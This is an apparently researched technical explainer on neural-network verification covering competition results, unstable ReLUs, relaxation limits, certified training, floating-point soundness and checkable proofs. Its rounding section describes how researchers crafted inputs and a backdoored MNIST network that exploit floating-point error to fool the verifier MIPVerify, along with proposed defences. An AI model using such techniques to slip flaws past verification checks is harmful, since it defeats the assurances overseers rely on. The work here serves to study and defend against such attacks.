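| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
| VGG-16 for ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 |

Kaulen and colleagues give the same sizes for the 2025 competition. The largest network is still VGG-16, which has been in a competition benchmark since 2022. It is an image classifier from 2014 with more than twice as many parameters as AlexNet.

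More teams were willing to attempt VGG-16 and the CIFAR-10 transformers in 2026 than in 2025. A benchmark enters the competition's main track if at least half of the teams vote for it, and these two entered in 2026 after being outside it in 2025.

The VGG-16 benchmark has 18 properties, with an average time limit of 20 minutes. They allow changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. A proof for one pixel covers a tiny part of the image's neighbourhood, so it shows much less than a proof of full local robustness on the same network.

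The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

These totals are weak evidence about the largest networks, because VGG-16 accounts for about 0.5% of the problems. Almost a third come from a benchmark of sentence classifiers with 128 hidden neurons and about 4,000 parameters each. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and calculates bounds but never splits a problem, settled 46% of all the problems.

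The results for one new benchmark are more informative because they cover every test image. Its six convolutional networks were trained with recent methods for producing classifiers that are accurate and easier to verify. Before the competition, the benchmark's creator ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table gives the results for the standard-width and wide versions.

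| Dataset and ε | Version | Correctly classified | Proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

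At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the standard network was proved robust for 35.5% of the images. In 2020, GPUPoly had proved its largest network robust for 23%, and that network was much less accurate. The improvement comes partly from better training and partly from better verification.

Network size still affects verification. At ε = 2/255, the wide network was slightly more accurate than the standard one, but α,β-CROWN proved fewer images robust and timed out more than twice as often. If every timeout had ended in a proof, the wide network would have reached 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the standard network. The tests therefore don't show which of the two is more robust.

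Reluplex itself has not reached this scale. *Conv-Reluplex* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a convolutional MNIST classifier with more than 4,000 ReLUs, but only to the fully connected part at the end. The convolutional and pooling layers first turn an image into a list of features. Reluplex then checks whether changing each feature by up to δ can change the label.

For one image of a 6, Reluplex proved that the label stays the same for δ = 0.2. For δ = 0.3, it found features that the network would classify as a 5. A separate procedure then searches backwards through the earlier layers for an image with those features. If there is no such image, the procedure discards the counterexample.

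The proof for δ = 0.2 concerns the features, so it does not establish how far the pixels may change. A small change to the image could move a feature by more than 0.2. Xu and colleagues say that networks for ImageNet have too many neurons for their method. Their statement is weak evidence about the limit in 2026, because the newest work they cite is from 2018 and other tools had already analysed much larger networks.

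### Transformers and language models

The two CIFAR-10 transformers in the competition are far smaller than transformers in ordinary use. One has two layers and the other has three, compared with 48 in GPT-2. Both classify about 60% of the test images correctly. The team that proposed them kept them small because transformers are difficult to verify.

The team also replaced layer normalization, which rescales values depending on the input, with batch normalization. After training, batch normalization is a fixed linear operation, which is much easier for a verifier to handle. The properties allow each pixel to change by at most 1/255, or one brightness level, and the time limit is 100 seconds.

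The proofs for the competition's sentence classifiers don't cover the language model. This large model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which is then reduced to 30 numbers. A small network uses these to decide, for example, whether the sentence asks if the user is talking to a robot. The verifier checks only this small network. It covers every point in a box around the numbers for several rewordings of a sentence, but the proof doesn't guarantee that another rewording will fall inside the box.

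In 2026, the developers of the verifier NeuralSAT released a paper on ZonoGPT, an abstract domain intended for large GPT models. But Ladner and Althoff found that same year that verifiers could not yet handle a whole language model.

Open-weight language models, whose parameters anyone can download, are much larger than any network in the competition. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, and Kimi K2, from July 2025, has about 1 trillion. Kimi K2 has about 7,000 times as many parameters as VGG-16 and 13 million times as many as the larger CIFAR-10 transformer. It uses only about 32 billion of them for each token, but that is more than 200 times as many as VGG-16 has.

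Measured by parameter count alone, the gap between verified networks and those in use has not widened since 2017. The larger Transformer of that year had 16,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, while Kimi K2 has 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. But the second ratio compares a language model with an image classifier, and some of the properties for VGG-16 allow only one pixel to change. Kimi K2 has millions of times as many parameters as the CIFAR-10 transformers, which are closer to it in architecture.

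## Why did larger networks defeat these tools?

Larger networks usually have more unstable ReLUs. Reluplex and Planet may have to split every one of them, and each split can double the work. AI2 and ERAN's fast analyses avoid this search, but they lose precision at unstable ReLUs, and the errors build up over the layers until the bounds are too loose to prove anything. The number of unstable ReLUs also depends on the perturbation bound, the number of inputs and the training method.

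### Unstable ReLUs and the cost of splitting

Suppose every input to a neuron in the first hidden layer can change by up to ε. The neuron's weighted sum can then change by up to ε times the total of its weights' absolute values. If this can change the sum's sign, the ReLU is unstable.

Take four neurons with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are both 0.5 in the original:

| Weighted sum | Original value | Range for ε = 0.2 | Range for ε = 0.1 |
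|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| x₁ − x₂ + 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.3 to 0.5 (unstable) | −0.1 to 0.3 (unstable) |
| 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.9 | −0.4 | −1.0 to 0.2 (unstable) | −0.7 to −0.1 |
| x₁ + 3x₂ − 1.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 to 1.4 (unstable) | 0.2 to 1.0 |

Halving ε leaves one unstable ReLU instead of three, so a verifier needs at most two linear programs instead of eight. The next layer also receives narrower ranges, which stabilizes more ReLUs there. If halving ε stabilizes 20 ReLUs across a whole network, the maximum number of linear programs falls by a factor of about a million.

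The number of inputs matters because in the worst case all their changes push the neuron's sum in the same direction. At the start of training, a neuron with n inputs typically has weights of about 1/√n, which keeps its sum at a similar size whatever n is. If each input can change by up to ε, the sum can change by about ε√n. For ε = 0.1, that is 0.22 with 5 inputs but 2.8 with the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

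*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) measured how verification time depends on unstable ReLUs. Its complete verifier uses the exact 0-or-1 encoding described in the section on Planet. The table gives averages per MNIST image at ε = 0.1.

| Network | Training | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | for verifiability, linear relaxation | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
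| Convolutional | for verifiability, linear relaxation | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Convolutional | on attacked images | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| Fully connected | on attacked images | 400 | 55 | 3.7 s |
| Fully connected | for verifiability, another relaxation | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

The two networks with 4,804 ReLUs have the same architecture, but the one with more unstable ReLUs took 39 times as long. It also took about three times as long as the network with ten times as many ReLUs.

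The last network took the longest to verify even though it had fewer unstable ReLUs than the third. One likely reason is that the verifier could not rule out any of the nine wrong labels from the computed bounds alone, while for the first two networks it could rule out almost seven on average.

Two experiments changed the number of unstable ReLUs directly. In the first, Tjeng and colleagues calculated the bounds as if the input could be any image, and applied the limit ε only in the final search. The network and the properties stayed the same, but the average number of branches rose from 2 to 650, and the search time from 0.08 to 56 seconds.

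In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) trained MNIST networks that differed only in how strongly the training penalized unstable ReLUs. Compared with no penalty, a strong one cut the number of unstable ReLUs by 84% and made verification 65 times faster, but lowered accuracy by one percentage point.

Size still matters, because each branch takes longer to process in a larger network. Bunel and colleagues measured 0.17 seconds per linear program on a network with 1,226 ReLUs and more than 2 seconds on one with 4,804. At those speeds, an hour allows about 21,000 linear programs on the smaller network but fewer than 1,800 on the larger.

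Xiao and colleagues also compared a small and a large MNIST network at ε = 0.3. The large network withstood a strong attack on slightly more images (93.3% compared with 92.1%), but the verifier, limited to 120 seconds per image, proved only 59.6% of its images robust, compared with 80.7% for the small one. The comparison is imperfect because they had to train the large network with looser bounds to save memory.

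### How errors build up over layers

Incomplete tools lose precision in two ways, and the first is clearest with boxes, which store a centre and a radius for each value. For a weighted sum, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the new centre as the weighted sum of the old centres plus the bias, and the new radius as the sum of the old radii, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. The ReLU then applies to both ends of the range.

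Consider a network in which every layer has the same two neurons:

a′ = ReLU(0.6a + 0.8b − 0.4)

b′ = ReLU(0.8a − 0.6b + 0.8)

At the start, a and b both lie between 0.9 and 1.1. These ReLUs are always active, and every second layer undoes the one before it, so after two layers a and b have their original values again. The box calculation can't detect this because it treats a and b as independent. It multiplies the radius by 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 in every layer:

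| Layer | Computed range of each sum | True range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 to 1.14 | 0.86 to 1.14 |
| 2 | 0.80 to 1.20 | 0.90 to 1.10 |
| 3 | 0.73 to 1.27 | 0.86 to 1.14 |
| 4 | 0.62 to 1.38 | 0.90 to 1.10 |
| 5 | 0.46 to 1.54 | 0.86 to 1.14 |
| 6 | 0.25 to 1.75 | 0.90 to 1.10 |
| 7 | −0.05 to 2.05 | 0.86 to 1.14 |

Suppose we want to prove that *a* stays above 0.5 in the last layer. This is true at any depth, but boxes can prove it only for networks with up to four layers. With boxes, the ReLUs also appear unstable by the seventh layer.

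A zonotope would give exact ranges here, because all the ReLUs are active and it tracks how a and b are related. Its errors begin at unstable ReLUs. When the input to one lies between −1 and 1, DeepZ adds a noise term between −0.25 and 0.25. If a neuron in the next layer combines 100 such outputs with weights of 0.1 or −0.1, these noise terms alone can move its sum by up to 2.5 in either direction. That may make the neuron's own ReLU appear unstable too, which adds another noise term.

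Measurements on trained networks show the same pattern. Xiao and colleagues found that simple ranges overestimated the number of unstable ReLUs in the third layer of their MNIST networks by 128.5%. A better version, which cancels repeated terms when ReLUs are known to be active, overestimated the number by less than 0.4% in the first two layers but by up to 36.8% in the third.

Tjeng and colleagues compared several incomplete methods with exact answers on small MNIST networks. Even the best method could only prove robustness to changes less than half the size of the smallest one that alters a label, so a network that is robust up to ε = 0.1 might be proven robust only up to 0.05. The gap was larger for deeper networks.

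### The convex relaxation barrier

More precise calculations can reduce these errors only up to a point if the tool relaxes each neuron separately. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) showed that many fast verifiers, including DeepZ and DeepPoly, approximately solve the same simplified problem, which replaces each activation function with a convex relaxation, a region that contains the straight line between any two of its points. For a single ReLU, the tightest such region is Planet's triangle, so no verifier of this kind can give better bounds than the exact solution of the problem with triangles.

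Salman and colleagues calculated that exact solution to see how much improvement was still possible. They solved linear programs to find the tightest bounds for every neuron, layer by layer, and then solved more to compare the output scores. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines.

The next table shows results for MNIST networks with only two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The third column gives the share of test images that the network is known to misclassify, either in their original form or after an allowed change. The other columns show how many images each method failed to prove robust.

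| Training | ε | Known errors | Exact solver, up to 1 hour | Exact solution with triangles | Fast method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.2% | 13.5% | 26.4% | 35.1% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4% | 48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 16.3% | 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| For verifiability | 0.1 | 14.5% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

For the network trained on attacked images, the fast method left 71.3% of the images unproved, and solving the triangle problem exactly reduced this only to 61.6%. The exact solver left 34.4% unproved. So at least 27% of all the images were robust, but no method that uses a separate triangle for each ReLU could prove it. This limit made little difference for the network trained for verifiability.

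In a second experiment, Salman and colleagues looked for the largest ε they could certify for ten images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For MNIST networks with ordinary training or training on attacked images, the smallest successful attack was 1.5 to 5 times larger than the certified ε. For CIFAR-10 networks, it was 1.5 to 2 times larger. The relaxation may not explain the whole gap, since the attack could have missed smaller changes that also fool the network.

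### Going past the barrier

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, use the larger of two numbers to show what separate triangles miss. For x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1,

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The ReLU's input lies between −1 and 1, so the triangle caps its output at 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5. Adding x₂ gives 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5, which reaches 1.5 when x₁ and x₂ are both 1, although the true maximum is 1.

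Because x₁ is at most 1, the ReLU's output is also at most 1 − x₂, so the output plus x₂ is at most 1. The triangle cannot include this constraint because it bounds the output using only the difference x₁ − x₂, not x₂ itself.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) used constraints that relate a ReLU's output to its individual inputs. Its fast algorithm did better than solving the triangle relaxation exactly on networks from the ERAN collection. Other tools, such as PRIMA, added constraints on several ReLUs together.

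But Mao and colleagues proved that no fixed convex relaxation is exact for all ReLU networks, even if it treats all the neurons in a layer together. They demonstrate this with two inputs between −1 and 1:

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

y = |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|

The pair (u₁, u₂) can be (2, 0) or (0, 2), but never (1, 1), which lies halfway between them. Any convex region that contains the first two points must also contain the third. At (1, 1), y would be 0, although its true minimum is 1. Multiplying the output weights by a large enough number makes this error as large as desired.

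Relaxing several layers together doesn't solve the problem either. For any fixed fraction of the layers short of all of them, even the tightest possible relaxation is off by an arbitrarily large amount on some networks.

Splitting overcomes the barrier. In the example, a verifier could consider the inputs where u₁ is inactive separately from those where it is active. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) would then be in different parts, and neither part would have to contain (1, 1). Branch-and-bound verifiers, such as MN-BaB, split repeatedly. Mao and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the tightest one-layer relaxation never needs more parts than relaxing each neuron separately. In one of their examples, it needs exponentially fewer parts than DeepPoly's relaxation, but the tightest relaxation takes a lot of computation.

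### Training networks to be verifiable

Instead of improving the verifier, researchers can train networks that are easier to verify. DiffAI and its successors calculate bounds during training:

1. They draw a box around a training image, with a radius of ε.
2. They pass the box through the network to get a range for every label's score.
3. They calculate the training error from the worst case, in which the correct label has its lowest possible score and the others have their highest.
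4. They adjust the weights to reduce this error.

If the correct label's score lies between 2 and 5 and another label's between 1 and 4, training uses the worst case, in which the scores are 2 and 4. The network therefore has to keep the ranges narrow as well as classify the image correctly. Training often begins with the ordinary error and a small ε, then shifts gradually to the worst-case error and the full ε.

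Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) compared several current training methods in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. All of them use simple ranges, the loosest relaxation. A network trained this way adapts to the loose bounds, so they can still be good enough for a proof. One of the methods, SABR, passes a smaller box, centred on an attacked version of the image, through the network. Another, MTL-IBP, uses a weighted average of the worst-case error and the error on an attacked image. Both give up some of the guarantee during training, and a complete verifier checks the finished network.

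The next table compares DiffAI's results, as Xiao and colleagues list them, with those of some of the best networks that Kaulen and colleagues trained. An image counts as proved only if the network also classifies it correctly.

| Dataset | ε | DiffAI (2018): correct | DiffAI: proved | 2026 network: correct | 2026 network: proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 96.6% | 82.0% | 98.5% | 94.0% |
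| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 62.0% | 52.2% | 82.0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 54.2% | 35.2% | 56.1% | 34.3% |

DiffAI's figures come from 500 images, with slightly smaller values of ε on CIFAR-10. Results improved a lot on MNIST and for the smaller change on CIFAR-10, but hardly at all for the larger one. Kaulen and colleagues also found that progress had stalled for larger changes. On TinyImageNet, at ε = 1/255, one of their best networks classified 39.8% of the images correctly and had proofs for 30.7%.

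The newer figures are probably somewhat too high, because Kaulen and colleagues followed the field's usual practice of choosing training settings by their results on the test images. When they chose the CIFAR-10 settings using separate images, the results were worse.

Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers label well over 90% of images correctly, so these networks lose more than 10 percentage points of accuracy at ε = 2/255 and more than 35 at ε = 8/255. Part of this loss comes from making the networks robust rather than verifiable, since training on attacked images also lowers accuracy.

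Xiao and colleagues' penalty for unstable ReLUs helps to separate the two. If a ReLU's input lies between l and u, the penalty is −tanh(1 + lu). It is 0.96 for an unstable ReLU with bounds of −1 and 3, but almost −1 for an active one with bounds of 1 and 3. They added it to training on attacked images, for a small CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255:

| Training | Correct | Withstood attack | Proved robust |
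|---|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 50.7% | 31.3% | 7.1% |
| With the penalty | 40.5% | 26.8% | 20.3% |

The penalty made the network less accurate and less resistant to the attack, but nearly tripled the number of proofs. A network can therefore yield more proofs without becoming more robust.

Training for verifiability has other limits. Xiao and colleagues note that a network trained for one relaxation may be hard to verify with another. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on how much security such proofs provide, training methods that use bounds worked with only a few kinds of architecture until very recently.

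### Was the limit intrinsic?

Much of the evidence suggests that the early limits came from the algorithms of the time, rather than its computers or the problem itself. In 2017, a complete verifier from Tjeng and colleagues was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex on small MNIST networks at finding the exact smallest perturbation that changes the label, although the Reluplex times came from other researchers' experiments.

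Small details of the method could greatly affect running time. In one test, Tjeng and colleagues replaced the separate lower and upper bounds in their ReLU encoding with a single symmetric limit, which several earlier tools had used. The average time per image rose from 3.5 seconds to 4,598 seconds, a factor of more than 1,300.

Their verifier also handled a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs and reached its time limit on only 0.31% of the images. The limit of a few hundred neurons therefore came from Reluplex, not from complete verification in general. But the large network's training had made it easy to verify, and it misclassified 73% of the original images.

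Faster computers and algorithms help much less when a verifier has to split many ReLUs. If each split doubles the work, a verifier 1,000 times faster can handle only about ten more splits. Salman and colleagues ran an exact solver for up to an hour per image on their 200-neuron network trained on attacked images, and the solver still left 18% of the images undecided at ε = 0.1.

More computing time also made little difference in Kaulen and colleagues' experiments. For SABR on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, reducing the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image cut the total verification time from 1,585 to 227 hours, and they still identified the same best networks. They report that even current complete verifiers often cannot decide hard properties.

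Better algorithms removed much of the early limit on network size, but unstable ReLUs still make verification hard. The general problem is NP-complete, so no algorithm is likely to remove this difficulty for every network. Later tools handled much larger networks partly because they used better bounds and faster hardware, and partly because researchers gave them networks and perturbation bounds that left few ReLUs unstable. An accurate network with ordinary training and a large perturbation bound can still require far too many splits.

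## Did faster arithmetic weaken the guarantees?

Faster arithmetic weakened the guarantees of Reluplex and Planet. Both methods are sound if every calculation is exact, but the programs round their numbers, and a rounding error can make a verifier report a false property as proved. DeepZ and DeepPoly avoid this by widening their bounds to cover the errors. Researchers have since used rounding to mislead other verifiers. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, can now produce proofs that a separate program can check.

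### Why exact arithmetic is slow

A computer can calculate exactly by storing every number as a fraction, but the numerators and denominators keep growing. For example, 3/7 × 5/11 is 15/77, and adding 2/13 gives 349/1001. Every pivot of the simplex method multiplies and divides many such numbers, and Reluplex may need millions of pivots for a large network. Katz and colleagues estimated that exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower than floating-point arithmetic.

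Floating-point arithmetic stores each number as a fixed number of digits and an exponent that gives its size. Double precision uses 64 bits and keeps about 16 decimal digits. Single precision, the usual format for running neural networks, uses 32 bits and keeps about 7 digits. The numbers never get longer, but the computer has to round the result of each operation.

### How rounding changes an answer

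Rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Label A's score is the sum of 1000, 1 and −1000, and label B's score is 0.5. A's exact score is 1, so A should win.

| Order of addition | First result | Final score of A | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 + 1, then −1000 | 1001, rounded to 1000 | 0 | B |
| 1000 − 1000, then +1 | 0 | 1 | A |

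Double precision has the same problem with larger numbers. Evaluating 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰ from left to right gives 0, but cancelling the two large numbers first gives 2020.

Rounding can undermine a proof in two ways. First, it can cause errors in the verifier's own calculations. If the verifier wrongly reports that a linear program has no solution, it may discard a branch that contains a counterexample. Second, even a perfect proof may not hold for the network in use, because the proof usually describes a network that calculates exactly and the real one rounds.

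*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the second problem. Mathematically, the activation function softsign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x increases, but in single precision its value falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.9374999 at x = 15.000003. A mathematically correct proof that softsign never decreases would therefore not hold for the program.

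### How the four tools handle rounding

Reluplex uses double-precision arithmetic and checks its accumulated error every 5,000 pivots. It puts the variables' current values into the original equations and adds up the discrepancies. If the total exceeds 10⁻⁶, it rebuilds the simplex tableau from the original equations. Rebuilding usually takes far fewer pivots than the search has made, so less error builds up. Most experiments needed at most two rebuilds.

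Katz and colleagues said that these checks increase confidence in the results but do not guarantee soundness. The checks measure errors in the variables' values but not in the bounds that Reluplex derives during the search, and one wrong bound can make Reluplex miss a real counterexample.

Planet also uses double precision. When it compares the values of two neurons, it treats one as smaller only if the difference is at least 0.0001. It has no other safeguard against rounding errors. Ehlers considered this sufficient for his experiments because the software that trained his networks tends not to produce extreme weights. He also found no disagreement between Planet and Yices, which uses exact arithmetic. But a fixed margin isn't enough for every network, since large enough weights can cause errors of any size.

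AI2's guarantee fails if rounding leaves some of a layer's true values outside the computed shape. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) name DeepZ and DeepPoly, but not AI2, as tools that account for rounding.

DeepZ and DeepPoly round lower bounds down and upper bounds up. With three significant digits, a range from 1.234 to 1.238 would become 1.23 to 1.24. The slightly wider range still contains every true value, so the proof remains sound. ERAN's refinement modes probably lack this protection, because they use mixed-integer solvers, which typically work in ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

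### Misclassified images that a verifier had ruled out

Other researchers had already seen Reluplex occasionally give wrong results on large benchmarks. Jia and Rinard went further and searched for such errors systematically. Their main target was MIPVerify, the complete verifier by Tjeng and colleagues, which uses the solver Gurobi. The search had three steps:

1. They darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust. Darkening it by a further ten-millionth of its original brightness would have made the proof fail.
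2. Among the altered images allowed by the perturbation bound, they looked for one where the correct label's lead was almost zero.
3. They repeatedly changed this image's pixels by tiny random amounts, at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ at a time, and kept the changes that reduced the lead. If the lead became negative, the network misclassified an image that MIPVerify had ruled out.

They tried this on 32 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, with five ways of calculating convolutional layers in PyTorch, a machine learning library. They succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases, including at least one for each method on each dataset. Winograd convolution, which is faster but rounds less accurately, was the most vulnerable method, with 32 of the 82 successes.

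These images lie at the edge of what MIPVerify can prove, so the result does not mean that a quarter of its proofs for ordinary images are wrong. But an attacker who can choose the network's input can also look for such images. Jia and Rinard warn that proving robustness for ε = 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999 does not guarantee robustness either, because the error can be much larger for some networks.

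It was harder to get a wrong result from CROWN, an incomplete verifier as precise as DeepPoly. CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the darkened ones, because its bounds were too loose to prove such close cases. Jia and Rinard then built a network specifically to cause a wrong result. CROWN multiplies the weights of several layers together before calculating its bounds, so its rounding errors differ from those of running the layers one at a time. The network's two scores were so close that this difference changed the label.

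### A backdoor that a verifier missed

An attacker who designs the network can cause much larger errors. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built a small network in which one neuron works as a switch. For some inputs, this neuron adds ω, −ω and 1, where ω is 2⁵⁴ or more. The network adds the 1 last and correctly gets 1. MIPVerify leaves the order of addition to its solver. If the solver adds 1 to ω first, rounding removes the 1 and the switch seems to be always off.

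They tried 8,500 versions of this network with each of Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK, the solver that Reluplex and Planet use. MIPVerify missed the counterexample every time.

Zombori and colleagues then used the switch to add a backdoor to an MNIST classifier. The top-left pixel is black in every MNIST image. If that pixel is brighter than 0.05, the switch turns on and the network shifts its answer by one, so a 3 becomes a 4. With ε = 0.1, an attacker could therefore make the network misclassify any image. MIPVerify reported such errors for only 4.38% of the test images, the same as without the backdoor.

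Such large weights are easy to notice, so Zombori and colleagues spread them over 20 or 50 layers of the small network, and the attack still worked almost every time. As a defence, they suggest randomly changing every weight by up to one part in a billion before verification, so that the two large numbers no longer cancel. This disabled the backdoor in about half of the cases, and in the others MIPVerify detected it for 98.3% of the test images. The classifier's accuracy did not change. The defence works against their particular attack, but they expect other attacks are possible.

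### Proofs that another program can check

A report that no counterexample exists is harder to confirm than a counterexample. In 2017, Katz and colleagues suggested that a verifier could produce proofs for a separate program to check. Isac, Barrett and colleagues added this ability to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022).

The proof is a tree that records the verifier's case splits. Each branch ends in a linear program with no solution, for which the proof lists one multiplier per equation. The checker multiplies each equation by its multiplier, adds the results, and confirms that the sum contradicts the variables' bounds. By Farkas' lemma, suitable multipliers exist for every linear program that has no solution.

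In the two-ReLU network from the first section, for example, suppose a violation needs y ≥ 1.5, and the current branch makes h₁ active and h₂ inactive. The equations are

h₁ − x = 0

y − h₁ − h₂ = 0

With both multipliers equal to 1, their sum is

y − x − h₂ = 0

But y is at least 1.5, x is at most 1 and h₂ is 0, so the left side is at least 0.5. This branch therefore contains no counterexample. The checker doesn't have to search or divide, and avoiding division helps to limit rounding errors.

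Some bounds come from the ReLU rule instead of the equations. For example, if a ReLU's output is at most 5, its input is also at most 5. The proof records each of these steps separately, and the checker accepts only steps from a fixed list of rules.

Isac and colleagues tested four properties on each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Marabou reported that 113 of the 180 queries had no counterexample. Its proofs contained more than 1.46 million final branches, and the checker rejected only 77 of them, in 16 proofs. The SMT solver cvc5, which uses exact arithmetic, then confirmed in less than 20 seconds each that none of the 77 had a solution, so Marabou's answers were right despite the errors in its proofs. This suggests that floating-point verifiers are usually correct on these networks, although the study did not check the original Reluplex runs.

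The checker must be reliable too. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's checker also uses floating-point arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents another checker, written in a language that allows mathematical proofs about programs. Its developers proved its central part sound, and it agreed with Marabou's checker on every proof they tested. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes that any verifier could export its multipliers as fractions, so that a small program could check them exactly.

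### What the proofs cost

In the 2022 experiments, producing proofs increased Marabou's running time by only 5.7% on average. But Isac and colleagues had turned off the methods for tightening bounds that did not yet support proofs, so the slowdown compared with the full program was probably larger. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) still described proof production as compatible with only some of the tool's features.

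The proofs can also become very large, because their size depends heavily on the number of case splits (*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, 2025). In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), Isac, Refaeli and colleagues therefore removed steps that the final proof does not need. The table gives averages for the two groups of larger networks they tested.

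| Networks | ReLUs | Version | Steps in the proof | Verification time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | original | 302,021 | 266 s | 66 s |
| ACAS Xu | 300 | reduced | 52,890 | 295 s | 8 s |
| MNIST | 1,750 | original | 49,202 | 1,278 s | 1,633 s |
| MNIST | 1,750 | reduced | 8,820 | 1,583 s | 266 s |

For the MNIST network, checking an original proof took longer than finding it. Reducing the proofs made checking much faster but verification somewhat slower. Both versions produce proofs, so the table does not show how much time Marabou would save by not producing them.

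Memory was an even bigger problem. With 16 GB, the original version ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries and solved the other 123. A simpler form of the reduction solved 151 and never ran out of memory, but hit the five-hour time limit on the other 29.

The MNIST network, with seven layers of 250 ReLUs, was the largest in these tests. Isac and colleagues included every competition benchmark that the proof-producing version could handle reasonably well, so that version's practical limit in late 2025 was probably a few thousand ReLUs at most.

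### Do the proofs hold for networks in use?

A checked proof rules out verifier errors, but it still applies to a network that uses exact arithmetic. DeepZ's outward rounding can also cover the network's own rounding errors, but only if the network performs its sums the way the analysis assumes. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order from ordinary processors, and some hardware uses only 16 or 8 bits per number.

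Continental (2026), a car-parts company working with researchers at the University of Szeged, uses the sum of 2⁵³, 1 and 1 in double precision to show that the order of addition matters. If a verifier adds the two ones first, the result is exactly 2⁵³ + 2, so even with outward rounding its range contains only that value. A network that adds 2⁵³ and 1 first, and then the other 1, gets 2⁵³, which is outside the range. A similar calculation can detect the precision in use, since 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. The project has developed two verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, meant to cover every order of addition.

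Another solution is to make the network's calculations exact. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and neuron outputs to multiples of fixed step sizes. If the correct result is always a multiple of 0.01 and the error is always below 0.005, rounding to the nearest multiple removes the error. The method requires training the network with those restrictions.

Manino and colleagues tested the more direct approach of verifying the network's program code, including its rounding. They ran eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, a verifier was right on 11% of the pieces and wrong on 3%. None could reliably check more than one layer at a time.

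## What did the size limit mean for proposals to make AI safe by proof?

The size limit prevented direct proofs about large networks. Even without that limit, a verifier would need a specification, and nobody can write a complete one for most of the tasks that people give to neural networks. Recent proposals therefore aim to prove properties of a whole system, or of each output before anyone acts on it. The network's size matters less in these proposals, but the proof usually requires a mathematical model of the surrounding world and holds only if that model is accurate.

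### The hope for verified AI

Researchers called for verified AI before Reluplex and Planet existed. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) named verification as one of four areas of research that would make AI systems robust. Participants in a 2015 conference contributed to the article, and more than 8,000 people signed an open letter based on it.

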